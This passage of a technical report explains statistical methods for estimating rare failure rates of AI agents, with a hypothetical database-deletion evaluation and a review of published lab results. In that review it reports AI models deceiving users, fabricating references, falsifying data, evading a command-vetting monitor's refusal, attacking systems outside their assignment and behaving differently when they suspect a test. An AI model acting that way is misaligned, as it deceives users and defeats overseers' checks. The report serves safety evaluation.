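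The fit is also biased, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the line has to leave out any strength with no observed failures. Suppose the true rate at some strength is 0.5%. A batch of 100 rollouts has a 39% chance of containing a failure, and if it does, the measured rate is at least 1%, twice the true value. Such points pull the lower end of the line upwards.

### A slope from a single batch

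Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs only one batch of judged outputs. It uses two versions of a model, $\ell_0$ after safety fine-tuning and $\ell_1$ before it. Increasing the strength reverses the fine-tuning, and values above 1 continue in the same direction until failures are common.

The batch has to come from an intermediate amplification strength, because too little amplification produces few failures and too much brings the rate close to 100%, where it can't rise further and the line bends. ALE finds such a strength without judging any outputs. It generates about 128 outputs at each of a range of strengths and uses the token probabilities to compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the blend has moved from the earlier model. If amplification only made failures more common, this distance would level off at $-\ln q$ once every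 output failed, where $q$ is the earlier model's failure rate (9.2 for a rate of 1 in 10,000). Amplification changes other things too, so ALE uses the curve of distance against strength only to guess where the failure rate is still growing steadily, and takes its batch at the upper end of that range.

The slope then comes from the failures in the batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over sampled failures, of how quickly each one's own log-probability changes with $s$:

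$$\frac{d \ln p}{ds} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(d_t - \bar d_t\big)\ \Big|\ \text{failure}\Big].$$

Here $d_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier model's probability for token $t$ to the fine-tuned model's, and $\bar d_t$ is its average over all the tokens the blend could have written at that point.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs fail at strength 4 and the average slope there is 1.7. The estimate for the real model, at strength 0, is $0.1 \times e^{-1.7\times4}$, or 1.1 in 10,000. If the slope gradually changes to 2.1 by strength 0, the true rate is 0.5 in 10,000, and if it changes to 1.3, the true rate is 2.5 in 10,000. When the slope changes by at most $C$ per unit of strength, extrapolating over a distance $\Delta$ can put the log-rate off by up to $C\Delta^2/2$, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. The error bands in the paper's plots of these lines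 don't include this error.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, all code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, with failure rates from 3% down to a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 judged outputs, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three of the direct count. On the 32 targets where they could also fit a line to four strengths using the same number of judged outputs, the line was typically off by a factor of 2.1 and ALE by a factor of 1.35.

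Neither extrapolation nor reweighting was better throughout. On one-line expressions, where failures take a single form, the best version of importance sampling was typically off by a factor of 1.19 and ALE by 1.36. The longer functions are the 12 targets on which importance sampling sometimes missed most of the failures, as described earlier. These are six of them, with both estimates taken from the same batch:

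| Direct count | Real failures that also appeared under amplification | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 in 1,000 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 3.9 in 1,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9 in 100,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 7.2 in 1,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The 41 targets exclude one pair of models. ALE gave no estimate for this pair because too many outputs in its batch had failed (698 of 1,024). Without the rule that withholds estimates in such cases, ALE would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. The researchers added that rule after they had the direct count for this pair. The choice of strength also affects accuracy beyond this pair. In a separate test, the number of estimates accurate to within a factor of three fell to 6 out of 35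 when the researchers moved the batch one unit further from the real model.

ALE also reduces the number of outputs that need judging more than the number that need generating. On the one-line expressions, it judged 14,300 outputs in total, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling, but it generated 50,200, including those from its search. The database company pays mainly to run its agents, so ALE would cut its costs by only about a tenth compared with importance sampling.

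For long rollouts, extrapolation has an advantage over importance sampling. The slope is an average of sums, not of products, so its error grows only with the square root of the number of altered tokens. In the earlier example with 800 altered tokens, the log-weight had a variance of 8, and importance sampling needed about 3,000 times as many rollouts. If the sums vary as much among failures as among other rollouts, the error in a slope estimated from 100 failures would change the extrapolated rate by only about $\sqrt{8/100}$, or 28%. But nobody has tested whether the line stays straight over so many tokens. ALE's tests limited outputs to 256 tokens and included none from a team of agents.

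### When amplification raises the wrong failure

A simple example, offered in response to Pernice and Aranguri's method, shows how a straight line can mislead. A model insults users in two ways. It calls them a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe variant often says "numbskull" but is no more likely than the real model to say "buffoon". If the variant says "numbskull" in 10% of replies, the blends behave roughly like this:

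| Strength | "Numbskull", per million replies | "Buffoon", per million replies | Any insult, per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 (real model) | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A line through the first three rows fits almost perfectly and predicts about 1 insult per million replies, but the true rate is 11 per million. Amplification has made the rarer insult so common that it hides the one that matters in the real model. The first visible sign of this is at strength 0.2, where the rate is 20 per million and measuring it takes hundreds of thousands of replies.

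Something similar seems to have happened in one of ALE's tests. The model had to write a function that reads a file, and fine-tuning had taught it to use a safe command for loading the contents. In the direct counts for two fine-tuned versions, every failure came from code that used the safe command but didn't handle the error a malicious file produced. Reversing the fine-tuning presumably brought back mostly the unsafe command. For one version, the extrapolated rate was only 12% of the direct count (the second row of the earlier table). For the other it was 86%, probably partly by luck.

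The database team has the same problem if the careless planner issues more deletion commands but sets no more retention rules than the real one. Importance sampling is at least right on average in this case, but a fitted line isn't. The company should therefore sort the failures at each strength by cause and fit a separate trend to each cause. If a cause doesn't become more common with strength, the trend can't be used to estimate its failure rate, and the company has to count those failures directly or find another way to amplify them.

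### From the tested scenarios to the riskiest one in deployment

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across scenarios and leave the model unchanged. Each scenario $i$ has its own failure probability $P_i$, which they call its elicitation probability. This probability can be far above zero even if the scenario has never produced a failure, so a test without failures still contains information about which scenarios come close to producing one.

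Their method converts each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln P_i)$, and looks at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of scenarios above a given score falls along a straight line:

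$$\ln \Pr(\psi > x) \approx a x + b \quad \text{for large } x.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of scenarios then multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 fails once in a million rollouts ($10^{-6}$) and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so for the riskiest request in 10,000 it should be about −2.7, a failure probability of 0.2%. The riskiest of the 50,000 requests in a month of deployment should fail about 1% of the time.

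They used the line to forecast the highest failure probability in deployment, the share of scenarios above a chosen probability, and the chance of at least one failure. Most of the tests asked Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. These forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% outside that range must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. When misuse forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. None of the tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, and the prompts used to make each forecast always came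 from the same source as those in the simulated deployment.

The method is hard to apply to the database team because its scores would be expensive to estimate. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed piece of text, which a model can compute in a single pass. A deletion can happen in many ways, so the company would have to run each request repeatedly. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would cost $200,000 and still couldn't measure failure probabilities much below 1%. The company could stop early on requests that look harmless, as Jones and colleagues suggest, or use a score based on near misses, if it can show that near misses predict deletions.

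Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the errors in these forecasts to three sources. The first is noise from the ranking of the top scores, which makes the forecast too high on average. When the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the forecast is typically as high as it should be for a deployment about 22 times the size of the test. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, dangerous kind of scenario that occurs in deployment but was missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low.

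The requests with two nearly identical database names are one such kind. More than half of all test sets of 1,000 requests contain none, but a month of deployment contains about 30. These requests fail 15% of the time, so if the line fitted to the other requests predicts a 1% failure rate for the month's riskiest request, the prediction is too low by a factor of 15. No forecasting formula can correct this if the scores of ordinary requests carry no information about the requests missing from the test set.

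Forecasts based on real prompts can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, and larger models weren't consistently easier to forecast. These forecasts used only 44 prompts each, far fewer than Jones and colleagues suggest in their example. For reply length and a toxicity rating, forecasts from 5,000 conversations were too high on average, apparently because the highest scores were close to a ceiling. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the usual bias makes a forecast cautious.

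Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become predictable. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts left models unable to reply properly, but a gentler version reduced the error about threefold without damaging ordinary replies. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

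### More repeats, more turns, more agents

Extrapolating to more runs also requires assumptions, even though nothing about the system changes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that if an evaluator runs each task $n$ times, the pooled counts generally can't determine what would happen over more than $n$ runs, however many tasks there are. In one set of mathematics problems, the results of 16 attempts per problem were compatible with a model leaving anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of the problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1–3.2%. The same mathematics applies when the database team carries out a scheduled maintenance request 1,000 times.

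A common approach is to assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does. Singh and Singh found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, such a forecast underestimated the share left unsolved by a factor of more than 85. On three other sets the forecast was much closer and overestimated that share by 6% to 43%.

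The simplest way to extrapolate to longer rollouts is to assume that every turn carries the same risk. Suppose the database team deletes data in 2 of 100,000 rollouts of 20 turns, or once in a million turns. Rollouts of 200 turns should then fail 2 times in 10,000. But if the agents' memory fills up after 100 turns and they lose the list of protected tables, the risk per turn might rise tenfold from there. The true rate would then be 11 in 10,000, and 20-turn tests could not have shown the increase. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each step its own baseline risk instead of assuming a constant one. An evaluator can use the same model to check whether the risk is rising, but only within the lengths tested.

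Group size can change which outcome is more likely, as well as how often it occurs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. For one pair of words, single Llama-based agents and groups of two to five favoured the first word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. An evaluator who tested only the smaller groups and assumed that larger ones would share their preference would have been wrong. A trend fitted to the smaller groups would at least have pointed in the right direction, because the second word was already becoming more common as group size increased. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

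Some trends do hold over a wide range. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice depends on the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. The curve kept the same shape across that range, but its parameters changed with group size, making larger groups, if anything, slightly easier to sway. Neither study measured rare failures, so neither shows how a deletion rate would change with team size.

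Raising load is the closest parallel to accelerated testing. The company could overload its servers so that timeouts become common, measure the deletions, and extrapolate down to normal traffic. If overloaded workers repeat commands in a way that never happens at normal load, the extrapolation may overestimate the rate. If most deletions at normal load come from misread requests, which don't depend on load, it will underestimate the rate. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* states the underlying assumption that there is one dominant failure mechanism and that the added stress speeds it up. Meeker lists extreme extrapolation, accelerated tests of whole systems, and poorly understood interactions between stresses among the method's pitfalls, and a test that raises load and team size together has all three.

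### Checking a trend before relying on it

The most direct check is to predict a rate that the fit hasn't used and then measure it. In the first example, the line through strengths 1, 0.8 and 0.6 predicts 32 deletions per 10,000 rollouts at strength 0.4. If the rate falls threefold per step below 0.6, the true rate at 0.4 is 53 per 10,000. With 5,000 rollouts ($10,000), the company would expect 27 deletions instead of 16, but the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors once the line's uncertainty is included. At strength 0.2, the line predicts 6.4 per 10,000, while the true rate under the same assumption is 17.8. With 10,000 rollouts ($20,000), the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, enough to cast serious doubt on the line.

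The withheld point should therefore be as close to the real system as the budget allows. A point in the middle of the fitted range tests very little, and in the example of the two insults, the trend would have passed even a check at strength 0.4. The evaluator should also choose the fitting range and the form of the trend before seeing the withheld result, because some curve will always fit if there are only a few points.

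The company can also test the whole procedure on a system that fails often enough for its rate to be measured directly. For example, if an older version of the team deletes data once in 1,000 rollouts, 11,100 plain rollouts measure that rate to within about 30%. If the extrapolated rate for the old version is wrong by a factor of ten, the company has little reason to trust the extrapolated rate for the new version. A good match is weaker evidence for the new estimate than a mismatch is against it, because the new version's remaining failures may have different causes.

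Two further checks need no new rollouts. Refitting the line without its highest or lowest point shows how much the estimate depends on the range of points used. If the token probabilities are available, the evaluator can also reweight the same failures by importance sampling, as ALE does. A large gap between the reweighted and extrapolated estimates means the trend is not linear, the batch has missed some kinds of failure, or the sample is too small.

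Singh and Singh recommend reporting estimates made directly from the data separately from predictions based on a model of the trend. For instance, if the company has also run the unmodified team 10,000 times without a deletion, it can report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 from those runs and a forecast of 1.3 in 10,000 from the line. If the trend does not stay straight, only the bound remains valid, and it is too high to show that the team meets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

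## One evaluation planned, run and reported

With $60,000, the database company can run 30,000 rollouts, just enough to show that its team meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 if none of them ends in a deletion. But a team twice as safe as the limit would fail that test 78% of the time, and the company would learn little about the rate or its causes. Suppose it divides the money like this instead:

| Part of the evaluation | Rollouts | Cost |
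|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Plain rollouts, one on each of 18,000 logged requests | 18,000 | $36,000 |
| Faster estimator | 6,000 | $12,000 |
| Cross-check on a request that often fails | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| Reserve for explaining surprises | 2,500 | $5,000 |

The drawback is that counting alone can no longer show that the team meets the limit. With no deletions in 18,000 plain rollouts, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 1.7 in 10,000, and a team exactly at the limit would produce no deletions 17% of the time. A pass therefore depends partly on the faster estimator, and the company should write down beforehand what counts as a pass. It might require no deletions in the plain rollouts, a faster estimate whose upper limit is below 1 in 20,000, and agreement in the cross-check.

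All the results for the database team below are hypothetical.

### The pilot

The company spends half of the pilot on 1,000 ordinary requests. They cost $2 each on average, but the longest rollout costs $31. Capping each rollout at $10 would save money, but it would cut off the longest rollouts, which may also be the most likely to fail. The test should therefore have a cap only if the deployed system will have the same one.

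The judge flags 3 of the 1,000 rollouts, and a person who reads them finds that all three are false alarms. At that rate the main run will produce about 54 false alarms, few enough to read. To look for misses, the company plants deletions in ordinary rollouts. The judge catches 48 of 50 deletions made by direct command but only 21 of 50 caused by retention rules. The company adds a program that compares the live database with every backup after 24 hours. Because it designed the program around the first set of deletions, the company plants 100 new ones to test the improved judge, which catches 95.

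To check for drift, the company runs the red team's request with two similar database names 200 times, then another 200 times a week later. It sees 31 deletions, then 28, so there is no sign of a change. The permissions also blocked deletions in 2 of the 1,000 ordinary rollouts. If the permissions block nine in ten attempts, that suggests about 2 completed deletions per 10,000 rollouts. Two events are far too few for an estimate, but they are a warning that the team may be close to the limit.

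The company changed the judge after seeing the pilot results, so it leaves the pilot out of the final count. It uses the last 600 pilot rollouts to test ways to make failures more common.

### Choosing the faster method

The choice depends on whether the evaluator can get token probabilities for the agent it would alter, can save and restore the whole team mid-rollout, and has a usable progress score.

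| Token probabilities | Save and restore | Progress score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Importance sampling or splitting, with the other as a check |
| Yes | Yes | No | Importance sampling or extrapolation |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Importance sampling or extrapolation |
| No | Yes | Yes | Splitting |
| No | Yes | No | Plain rollouts, with dangerous requests sampled more often |
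| No | No | Yes or no | Plain rollouts, with dangerous requests sampled more often |

The extrapolation method of Reichherzer and colleagues needs the full set of next-token probabilities from both versions of the model, which must share a vocabulary. When both extrapolation and importance sampling are possible, importance sampling suits short alterations, because over long ones a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

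The database company hosts an open model for its planner, so it has access to the token probabilities. Its backups are in a cloud account that nobody can restore to an earlier state, which rules out splitting. The company therefore chooses importance sampling and changes the sampling probabilities for only the first 50 or so tokens of each plan.

It also decides in advance to withhold the estimate if the average weight of all rollouts isn't close to 1, or if a single failure carries more than a tenth of the total weight.

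### When the two results disagree

The main run gives these results:

| Test | Rollouts | Deletions | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 18,000 | 3 | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| Importance sampling | 6,000 | 300 | 0.12 in 10,000 |
| Cross-check, plain | 500 | 76 | 15.2% |
| Cross-check, importance sampling | 1,000 | 420 | 14.6% |

Three deletions in 18,000 plain rollouts give an upper confidence bound of 4.3 in 10,000. The matching lower bound, the rate at which three or more deletions would have had only a 5% chance, is 0.45 in 10,000. The importance sampling estimate is well below that, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.15 in 10,000. If that estimate were right, only about one in 700 evaluations of this size would produce three or more deletions in plain rollouts.

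Until the company can explain the gap, it can claim only what the plain rollouts support. After allowing for the 5% of deletions that the judge misses, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1.8 in 10,000, or about 9 deletions a month, and the rate is at most 4.5 in 10,000. The team has not met the limit. It would be wrong to average the two estimates, since they can't both be right, or to report only the lower one.

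The company starts with the checks that take the least work, confirming that both tests used the same failure definition, judge, mix of requests and model versions. It also uses the 500 plain runs in the cross-check to check for drift. Half of them took place midway through the campaign and half at the end, and the rate held steady. Somebody then reads the deletions and finds that all three in the plain rollouts came from retention rules, while all 300 in the altered rollouts came from direct commands.

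The company computes the importance weights of the three plain failures from their logs. The weights are between 4 and 9, so the altered planner writes such plans less often than the real one. At a typical weight of 6, the 6,000 altered rollouts should contain 0.17 retention-rule deletions on average, and the chance of seeing none was 85%. The cross-check missed the problem because the red team's request leads only to direct deletions. The cross-check needed a second request that often produces a bad retention rule.

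The company then spends $2,160 of the reserve on a better estimate. Of the 18,000 requests, 27 were for the team to shorten a retention period, and all three deletions occurred among them. The company reruns each of the 27 requests 40 times, because rerunning only the three that failed would overstate the risk. The team deletes data in 119 of the 1,080 reruns, or 11%. Such requests make up 0.15% of the work, so they contribute about 1.7 deletions per 10,000 requests. Including direct commands brings the total to about 1.8, in line with the plain count of three in 18,000. The relative error is around 30%, mostly because there are so few requests of this kind. This total covers only the two known ways of losing data, whereas the bound of 4.5 also covers ways that nobody has noticed.

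The obvious repair is to hold every retention change until a person approves it. The company then needs to run fresh rollouts with the repaired team. If it only rescored the old logs, it would find that the new rule would have stopped all three deletions and count no failures in 18,000 rollouts, even if most of the risk remained. For example, if deletions had 100 equally common causes, repairing the three that happened to appear would remove only 3% of the risk.

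### Reading laboratories' results in the same way

Readers of a published safety result can ask how many rollouts it includes, which scenarios they cover, and who or what scored them. The evaluation of 2,800 rollouts mentioned at the start of this report comes from a study of training against scheming. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in it. If the rollouts were independent, the upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the database company's limit. The bound would rise to about 6 in 1,000 if the rollouts were 28 scenarios run 100 times each with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, because they would then be equivalent to only about 470 independent rollouts.

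The deception check of o1 had a much larger sample. It flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, which the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, reports as 0.17% (OpenAI, 2024). Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of 0.15% to 0.20%. However, the prompts were synthetic, and the responses came from o1-preview, an earlier version.

The judge, a prompted GPT-4o, was 92% accurate on a small internal set, but that figure doesn't separate misses from false positives. The judge flagged under 0.2% of all responses, so its false-positive rate on them can't be much higher than that, but no similar figure limits its miss rate.

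The total also depends on what counts as deception. In 91 of the 180 cases, the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In 43, it made up facts or references, and its reasoning showed that it knew they were made up. The other 46 were relatively harmless. Counting only the 43 gives about 4 in 10,000, about a quarter of the rate for all 180.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several zeros. In one test, the model used workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, much like the red team's request, and the reported rate of "destructive action" was 0.0%. OpenAI gives no sample size or interval. A rate of up to 5 in 10,000, five times the database company's limit, could be rounded to 0.0%. The smallest nonzero figures in the same table are 0.2% and 0.3%. If those are single failures, each category had only a few hundred runs,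 and no failures in 400 runs would give an upper bound of about 0.7%.

Another test begins just after Auto-review, a second model that vets risky commands, has refused a command. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the refusal but doesn't state the number of rollouts in the text. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 5% of rollouts, and in 7.3% on a slightly updated version of the test.

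Other results in the same document give enough information to calculate a bound. OpenAI had Astra write a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning flagged 34 turns at severity 3 or higher, a level that includes deleting cloud data without approval, and none at severity 4. The safety organisation Apollo Research ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 rollouts. When the prompt explained the harm that would follow, Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 rollouts.

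| Result | Sample | Scenarios | Judge | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, deception | 180 of 102,443 | Synthetic chat prompts | GPT-4o, 92% accurate on a small set | 0.15% to 0.20% of responses flagged |
| Astra, destructive action | 0.0%, size not given | Adversarial workplace tasks | Not described | No bound |
| Astra, evading Auto-review | None, size not given in the text | Tasks that start after a refusal | Not described | No bound |
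| Astra, severity 4 | 0 of 54,218 | Employees' coding tasks, last turn only | Monitor that reads the reasoning | At most 5.5 in 100,000 turns flagged |
| Astra, falsified data | 0 of 20,000 | One task, with the harm explained | Not described | At most 1.5 in 10,000 on that task |

The last bound applies only to a single scenario with one prompt. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A single scenario can also produce an alarmingly high rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The exercise had internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched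 off, so that rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

A failure rate also depends on the unit it is counted in. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions." If each rollout contained 100 completions, those actions could have occurred in up to about 1% of rollouts.

A very large denominator can also make a failure rate misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth in transcripts it left out. A wider scan of about 481 million found the same four and no others as serious. Dividing 4 by 481 million would give a tiny, meaningless rate, because the wider scan deliberately included many transcripts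 from systems without internet access, where no such break-in could happen.

### What the report has to contain

The company's report should let a reader redo the calculation and tell when it no longer applies. It should include the importance sampling result, labelled as an estimate for direct commands only, and describe what each deletion destroyed. Rabanser and colleagues likewise report safety separately from an agent's overall reliability score.

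The estimate would be void even if every number in the report were correct if, for example, the agents behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that this suspicion had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If the database agents suspected a test in a random 43% of rollouts and never deleted anything in those, the bound would rise by a factor of about 1.75. If they were suspicious mainly of the dangerous requests, the test would give no useful bound.

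At a minimum, the report needs these entries:

| Item | The database company's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure event | Within 24 hours, a production record that the request did not ask to remove is missing from the live database and every backup |
| Scenario distribution | Random draw from the company's log of ordinary months, without quarter-end |
| Versions | Exact models, prompts, tools, permissions and server software; control request stable at 14% to 16% |
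| Scenarios and repeats | 18,000 requests, one rollout each |
| Failures | 3, all through retention rules, with the records lost in each |
| Judge error | 95 of 100 planted deletions caught; a person read every flag |
| Interval method | Exact one-sided 95% binomial bound, divided by 0.95 for missed deletions: 4.5 in 10,000 |
| Stopping rule | 18,000 rollouts, fixed before the first one |
| Assumptions | Independent rollouts; the judge catches 95% of real deletions, as it did of planted ones |
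| Conditions that void the estimate | Any change of model, prompt or permissions; a different mix of requests; deliberate attacks; agents that act differently when they suspect a test |
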